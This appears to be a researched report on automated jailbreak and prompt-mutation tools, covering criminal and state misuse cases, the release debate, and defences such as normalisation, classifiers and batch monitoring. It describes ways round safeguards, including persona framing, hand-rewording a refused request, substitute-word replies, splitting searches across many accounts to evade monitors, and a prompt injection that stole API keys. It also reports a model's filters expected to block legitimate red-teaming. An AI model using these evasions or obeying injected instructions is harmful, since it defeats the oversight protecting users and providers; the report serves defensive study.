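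On 21 June Trim returned with a product, an automatic scanner that looks for weaknesses in websites. It combined Claude Opus 4.8, an open-weight model and 14 conventional security tools. By Maor's dates, the product came 100 days after the guide. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) dates the guide to 31 March instead of 13 March, which would make the gap 82 days.

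Maor, of the security company Cato Networks, calls the case a blueprint that other criminals are beginning to follow. However, the only evidence that the jailbreaks worked is Trim's own claims and a reply from another forum user. Maor also emphasizes the scanner's use of a leaked system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) from Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't treat their extraction as a cybersecurity risk.

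Spies have used the same kind of framing. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how the hacking group UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a security expert, then asked for help finding flaws in devices such as routers. PROMPTSPY, a piece of Android malware, contains a fixed prompt that gives the model a harmless role. Another group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check attack code, not to find a jailbreak.

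Stolen access plays a larger part than jailbreaks in the cyber cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys. A program rotated the keys, so the activist's requests mixed with those of the keys' real owners. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* reports that a lone fraudster also had a jailbroken Gemini rotate stolen keys. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* that by October 2026 attackers had built an AI agent that takes over models left exposed online.

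Anthropic also describes a case in which a user reworded a request by hand. A pro-Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic used Claude to score radio staff, partly on their politics. When Claude objected to the political criterion, the propagandist gave it a neutral name and continued.

The closest thing to mutation in Anthropic's cyber cases is a prompt injection. A Russian-speaking attacker obtained an AI vendor's API keys by planting instructions in a system the vendor used for automated evaluations. The attacker then tried similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in four days, adapting the method slightly for each. Anthropic doesn't say whether a program wrote the adaptations.

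Users of criminal forums also advertise jailbreaks, but an advert is weak evidence that a jailbreak works. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* reports that on 10 June 2026, a day after Anthropic released Fable 5, a forum user claimed to have extracted and bypassed its system prompt. Red Hot Cyber's *"Jailbreak as a Service" is Coming* (2025) describes an earlier offer of a version of Grok that ran on a specially written system prompt. Sophos (2026) found some forum users selling API keys and others hiring people to write prompts, while a few doubted that AI would change their work.

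### Why a mutation tool might go unseen

A provider sees the prompts that reach its service but not how they were produced. If an attacker pastes one result from a transform suite into a chat window, the provider sees a single odd message. An attacker can also run the whole search locally on an open-weight model and send only the best variants to the target service.

Attackers can hide the size of a jailbreak search by spreading prompts across many accounts. If a program divides 500 prompts evenly among 50 accounts, each account sends only ten. Google Threat Intelligence Group found attackers using software that combines many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind one connection, and trying out scripts that register new accounts automatically.

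The published record is also selective. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, and warns that they aren't typical. Anthropic has separately studied 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks since February 2024. Both figures include only the misuse that the companies caught.

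Still, the lack of reported cases is some evidence that attackers rarely use mutators. Hundreds of close variants of a refused request are easy to notice, and Google did notice APT45's repetitive prompts. Attackers also know how to automate a similar process. Anthropic found a Russian espionage group whose AI agents tested its malware against security products and rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. An automatic mutator runs the same cycle on prompts, with a judge in place of the security products.

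Attackers may not need automated prompt mutation to jailbreak models. Defenders make many of the same requests, such as checking code for flaws, so claiming a plausible job title may be enough to get help. In early 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no "breakthrough capabilities" for getting past the core safeguards of frontier models, but the attackers it followed still got plenty of use out of AI.

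### What the tools add when other models refuse less

In September 2026 the data company Scale AI sent 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse to six models. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the most permissive, an open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 44% of them. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and two of them stayed below 1%. A language-model judge counted an answer as harmful if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

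An attacker who gets a good answer from the open-weight model does not need a mutation tool. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can also remove its refusals, as Trim suggested, and no provider will see the prompts or close their account.

But a permissive model is a full substitute only if its answers are as useful, and the published percentages don't measure that. Attackers' choices suggest that many still prefer frontier models. Trim recommended open-weight models to others but kept Claude for the scanner's most serious findings. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two operations, probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT through VPNs, even though China's strategy for such work emphasises local open-weight models. OpenAI couldn't tell why they chose ChatGPT. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell,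 2026) reports that average underground prices for access to Gemini, Claude and AI coding tools more than doubled in 2026. Some buyers, though, may want free computing power more than better answers.

The closed models' low scores also come from single-message prompts that people wrote in advance. A program that revised its prompts after every refusal might get more answers, so these scores don't show how well the models would resist a persistent attacker. A mutation tool would be most useful to someone who wants help that only a frontier model can give.

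Anthropic uses this comparison in a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks. In one example, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe software flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious at the time if no other tool could find the flaw. It would now rate zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

Tools that search for prompt injections may add more to what attackers can already do than tools that search for jailbreaks. A person who wants malware can switch to a more permissive model, but a person who wants to hijack a company's email assistant has to attack whichever model the company uses.

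### The argument over release

Published tools most clearly benefit people who have to defend AI products. A small company can test its kitchen assistant with PyRIT or garak, but would struggle to build either. Published code also lets researchers check and improve each other's work. After Yu and colleagues released GPTFuzzer's code, other researchers ran it, found where it wasted queries and measured their own tools against it. Many of the techniques are already public, too. Reddit users were swapping role-play prompts in 2022, and a beginner can write a Base64 transform in a few minutes.

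Packaging can matter even when the techniques are old. Failure First considers G0DM0D3 valuable to researchers but also a concern, because it turns attacks that most research only describes into modules that anyone can run. One module sends a prompt to dozens of models and scores each reply out of 100, with 25 points for not refusing. This automates the search for a permissive model, which an attacker would otherwise do by hand.

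Another objection to making these tools public is that an attacker can use a new tool on the day it appears, while a developer has to find the weakness, fix it and check that the fix doesn't block harmless requests. A company that runs an old copy of an open-weight model may never get the fix.

Anthropic's draft scale helps to separate these arguments. It adds scores for four factors, but a jailbreak with zero capability gain rates zero regardless of its other scores. Anthropic designed the scale for single jailbreaks, so the last column here is an extrapolation.

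| Factor | What raises the score | Likely effect of publishing a mutation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The answers take attackers beyond the tools they already have | None if another available model gives the same answers |
| Breadth | One technique works on many tasks | Higher if the tool finds reusable templates |
| Ease of weaponization | The attack takes little effort or skill | Higher, because the program does the work |
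| Discoverability | Attackers can easily obtain the technique | Higher, because the technique is public |

The objections to packaged tools mostly concern the last two factors, and the argument from open-weight models concerns the first, so both sides can be right about the same tool. Publishing it does little harm while people use it to get answers available elsewhere, but much more harm once it gets them something no other model will provide.

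Developers of these tools differ in how much they publish. Bugnot and colleagues, who tested every ordered pair of 12 transforms, withheld some details of their study. This makes the work harder to repeat but probably hinders attackers little, since few of the pairs did better than a single transform.

OpenAI kept GPT-Red for internal use. It says this keeps the malicious capabilities it trained into GPT-Red away from attackers, while its own models still learn from the attacks. Constantin (2026) writes more dramatically, in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, that the model works too well to release. OpenAI's announcement does include the text of an injection that GPT-5.1 followed and GPT-5.6 resisted.

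Keeping GPT-Red private seems reasonable. Few attackers could afford the computing power to train an equivalent, so withholding it, unlike withholding a Base64 converter, denies them something they can't easily replace. GPT-Red also specialises in prompt injection, where attackers can't switch to a model that's easier to attack. The downside is that outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's comparison with human testers, and other companies can't use GPT-Red to harden their own agents. For those companies, OpenAI's *Red teaming* recommends the open-source version of Promptfoo.

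Researchers can also publish a method and work with developers on the fix. The UK AI Security Institute described Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for repeatable ways around a model's safeguards. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* credits this research with prompting targeted patches that make this class of attack harder to use at scale. OpenAI has an interest in presenting its response as a success, but the case shows that publishing an automated attack can lead to repairs.

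### Rules and protection for testers

A tester needs permission from whoever owns the system. OpenAI tells users of its red-teaming service to submit only code and other assets that they own or are expressly authorised to test. They need OpenAI's written permission to use the service to look for vulnerabilities in third-party code, even if that code is open source.

A tester may need permission from more than one company. The owner of the kitchen assistant can authorise tests of its own product, but the assistant probably runs on another developer's model, and that developer's terms also apply. The developer can't easily distinguish a tester's hundreds of forbidden requests from a criminal's, so a tester without an agreement may lose the account.

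Some developers have set up ways to report what testers find. Anthropic accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Its draft scale also favours private reports, giving a jailbreak zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and the full score if it is public. After GPT-Red broke into the office vending machine's agent, OpenAI similarly disclosed the weaknesses so that new safeguards could be tested.

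Government testers get much deeper access than independent ones. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse to test, along with versions of its models with some guardrails removed and internal guidance on its policies. An outside researcher with an ordinary account has none of this. Models can also refuse to help security professionals with legitimate work. Anthropic expects Fable 5's filters to block penetration testing and red-teaming until the company has better ways to give access only to people it knows are legitimate.

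The law gives independent testers only partial protection. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing a tester or closing an account, and it doesn't apply in other countries. It also concerns security flaws, and a chatbot that gives an answer its developer prohibited may not have one in the legal sense. Testers are better protected if they have written permission that names the systems, the methods and the period of the test.

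## Which defences hold against large numbers of variants?

No published defence holds against every attacker who can keep trying and adapt. The best-supported approach combines classifiers that check both the prompt and the reply with monitoring across many prompts for signs that someone is searching for a jailbreak. Checks on a single prompt take less computation, but each catches only certain kinds of variant.

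### Restoring the plain text

Text normalisation converts a prompt to plain form before a filter checks it. A program replaces Cyrillic look-alikes with Latin letters, removes invisible characters and turns "br34d r3c1p3" back into "bread recipe", so the filter has to recognise only the plain request.

*Baszta* (2026) measures how much normalisation helps a Polish safety classifier. Six kinds of spelling change, applied to 520 prompts, altered 8.7% of the classifier's verdicts. Normalisation cut that to 3.0%, and look-alike letters no longer altered any verdicts. However, the normalisation program was undoing changes that the researchers had made themselves, and the classifier had already been trained on three of the six kinds. The researchers acknowledge that the test doesn't cover an attacker who adapts.

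Normalisation needs a rule for each transform. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a scanner for AI payment agents caught instructions written with look-alike letters or zero-width characters, but it needed a separate decoding step for Base64. The researchers didn't test layered encodings, although Bugnot and colleagues argue that defences must allow for combinations of transforms. A program can keep decoding until the text stops changing, but only if it recognises each layer. Decoding doesn't help when the request is hidden in a story, such as one about a ship's galley, because the text isn't encoded.

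The filter and the model may also read different text. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends checking both the raw and the normalised text, and raising an alert if normalisation removed control or formatting characters. Invisible characters are suspicious even in a harmless-looking question, although emoji and Persian text use some of them legitimately.

### Two early defences: improbable text and altered copies

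In 2023 researchers were mainly worried about GCG, which adds a string of near-gibberish to a request. A perplexity filter looks for such strings by measuring how surprising a language model finds the text:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the i-th token given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. In an early test, nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000.

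*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) found that GCG could not easily produce text that was both effective and probable enough to pass a perplexity filter, though the filter could also flag harmless prompts. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) used the word "purple" as a harmless stand-in for a forbidden answer. The filter perfectly separated the original attack strings from ordinary prompts, but strings from an attack adapted to the filter were rated much more probable than ordinary prompts.

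Fluent jailbreaks can pass a perplexity filter without being adapted to it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested 100 jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, including role play and hypothetical scenarios, and the filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds. The paper reports this as 0 detections in 3,000 records, but those records are the same 100 prompts counted for six models and five thresholds. A perplexity filter might still catch the scrambled spellings that Best-of-N produces.

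*SmoothLLM* (2023) exploits a different weakness of GCG. Its strings are fragile, and inserting random characters equal to 10% of a string's length cut the attack success rate to below 1%. The defence therefore makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, gets a reply to every copy and goes with the majority. This is a form of randomised smoothing. If the changes break the attack in each copy with probability α, the chance that they break it in at least half of N copies is

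Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

If a defence works independently on each copy with probability α, voting over ten copies works 99.4% of the time when α is 0.8, but only 3.3% when α is 0.2. Voting therefore makes a defence that usually works much stronger and one that usually fails much weaker.

Typos rarely break fluent jailbreaks such as the bakery story, so α is close to zero for most of them. When Pratap and colleagues tested SmoothLLM with ten copies on six open models, the average attack success rate was 15.2%, compared with 13.3% without it. On Microsoft's Phi-4, it rose from 24% to 38%. They suggest that the typos disturbed wording that the model had learned to refuse, which is what Best-of-N does on purpose. The rise on Phi-4 may also be luck, since the study made 30 such comparisons and a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the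 time.

Four of the six models refused all 100 jailbreaks without a defence, so the defences had little to improve. Paraphrasing the copies, which keeps the bakery story's request for the recipe, did no better than adding typos, with an average success rate of 16.0%.

### Classifiers that read the prompt and the reply

A filter that also reads the reply doesn't have to recognise every disguise, because it can look for the forbidden answer. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do this with two models, one for prompts and one for replies. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how they trained them. For the kitchen assistant, the steps would be:

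1. The developers write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. Advice on storing a baguette is allowed, but quantities for a loaf are not.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests and replies of both kinds.
3. Programs turn these into many variants by translating them, rewording them, putting them into known jailbreaks and combining these changes. A language model also invents new attacks from descriptions of known ones.
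4. The developers fine-tune the two classifiers on the variants, along with ordinary harmless text.

The classifiers learn that a bread request in French and the same request in a bakery story belong in the same category. If the rules change, the developers can generate new examples. Rapid response also trains a filter on generated variants, but it generates them from attacks that have already worked.

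The reply classifier scores the text as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway through. For this to work, the product must also stop sending text when the classifier flags a reply. In one test, a programming error let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

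The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the researchers trained a second version, aimed at chemical weapons. This version refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts held back from training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It increased refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. These increases are moderate, but the 3,000 hours of human testing covered only the prototype.

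### The successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how later testers got around the pair of classifiers by scattering pieces of a request through harmless text or having the model reply in substitute words. For example, if the prompt says to call flour "sand", a reply about mixing "sand" with "rain" looks harmless to a classifier that checks only the reply. These tricks also made the answers worse. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, relative drops (or "jailbreak taxes") of 56% and 34%.

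The successor uses an exchange classifier, which reads each reply together with its prompt. Running it on all traffic would take a lot of compute, so a lighter check called a probe runs first. The probe is a simple calculation on values the guarded model has already computed while writing its reply. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than either does alone.

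Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each stage of the design. They counted a weakness as serious if exploiting it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight weapons questions.

| System | Computing cost | Attack prompts | Serious weaknesses | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
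| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is much better established than the gain in strength. If the final system were as weak as the first, testers would have found an average of 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 prompts. If discoveries are independent, they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

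Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Paid testers also found none for the system in the third row, but experts outside the paid programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the refused requests may have been harmful, so the rate of wrong refusals could be lower. Scientists may see a higher rate, because an earlier version of the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. The system covers only a few weapons-related subjects, and a filter for every forbidden subject would probably make more mistakes.

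Judging each message in a conversation separately seems to work less well. Pratap and colleagues added up suspicion scores across each of 6,000 four-turn conversations in which an attacker gradually approached the request. The monitor flagged 12% of the conversations in which the attack succeeded and 15% of the others. The researchers call the flags in the second group false alarms, though those conversations were apparently failed attacks. They chose the scoring rule themselves because the monitor's developers hadn't specified one, so another rule might do better.

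### Looking for the search

An automatic mutator usually fails many times before it succeeds, and a provider can look for those failures. The simplest measure is a rate limit, which caps how many prompts an account may send in a given period. With a limit of 100 a day, a search of 1,000 queries takes ten days on one account or one day on ten accounts.

A provider can also count how many requests from each account a filter flags. Suppose someone sends the kitchen assistant 1,000 variants of a request for a bread recipe, either from one account or from 100 accounts that send ten each. The provider investigates any account with three or more flags.

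| Share of variants the filter flags | Total flags | Average flags per account, with 100 accounts | Accounts with three or more flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 5 | about 95 |
| 10% | 100 | 1 | about 7 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.1 | probably none |

Even a filter that catches only 1% of variants would almost certainly produce three flags if they all came from a single account, but it would have to catch a much larger share if they were spread across 100 accounts.

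Lowering the threshold to one flag would catch many innocent users. If the filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless prompts, and a million customers send ten prompts each, about 5,000 of them would be flagged at least once. At a detection rate of 10%, about 65 of the attacker's accounts would be mixed in with them. In practice, flags also cluster, so a novelist working on a bakery scene might get three in an afternoon.

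Batch monitoring looks for related prompts across accounts. In the example, 100 flags on similar requests for bread recipes would stand out even if no account had more than two. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built to catch cyberattacks divided among many accounts. It scores how suspicious each request is and groups it with similar ones. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the worst examples together. The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

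| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.5% |

These refusal rates would be a serious problem for a large service, since 1.5% of a million harmless conversations is 15,000. A real provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and Brown and colleagues found that the monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. A provider could use the results to choose which accounts to investigate instead of refusing requests automatically.

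The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it wasn't designed to do. Six testers attacked it for two months, using 1,159 user identities, and tended to reuse variants of the same jailbreak after switching accounts. As related requests accumulated across sessions, the monitor flagged more requests.

Tests of automated jailbreak searches provide evidence both for and against monitoring prompts in groups. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an automated search defeated leading classifiers but triggered many flags, so its developers recommend batch-level monitoring. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found that judging groups of similar prompts cut the success rates of two automated searches from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%, but that attackers who adapted to the monitoring still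 succeeded.

Monitoring also requires a record of past conversations, and some business customers don't let the provider keep one. Anthropic began a public beta of a tool for these customers in November 2026. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the tool looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes monitoring alongside safeguards that block requests.

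Monitoring has little to find when an attacker's search is short or runs mostly on an open model. It therefore works best when the classifiers are already strong enough to force an attacker into a long search.

### How to test a defence

Suppose a filter blocks 990 of 1,000 saved variants of the bread request, for a score of 99%, and all ten that get through are set on a radio quiz. An attacker who notices the pattern will write only radio quizzes, and most of them may work. The score is an average over the tester's prompts, so it doesn't show how well the filter holds against an attacker who chooses the prompts it handles worst.

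Developers may have trained a defence on the same public prompts they use to test it. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-perfect scores on public test sets were often among the easiest to break. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 published defences they tested. They recommend that testers learn how a defence works, design attacks for it and have plenty of computing power. Human testers should get the same information. A defence that survives these tests may still fail against attacks that nobody tried.

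Pratap and colleagues suggest writing down the assumptions behind a defence before testing it. SmoothLLM relies on small spelling changes breaking an attack, so a tester should begin with attacks that survive typos. They also recommend testing conversations as well as single prompts. One of their models refused all 100 single-prompt jailbreaks but complied in 76% of the four-turn conversations. The test should include harmless requests too, especially ones that resemble jailbreaks.

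If every defence eventually fails, the effort needed to break it is more informative than a pass or fail result. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute broke every system it tested, but the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares models by what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably. Under identical conditions, two of four leading models held, while the other two each broke for less than $300.
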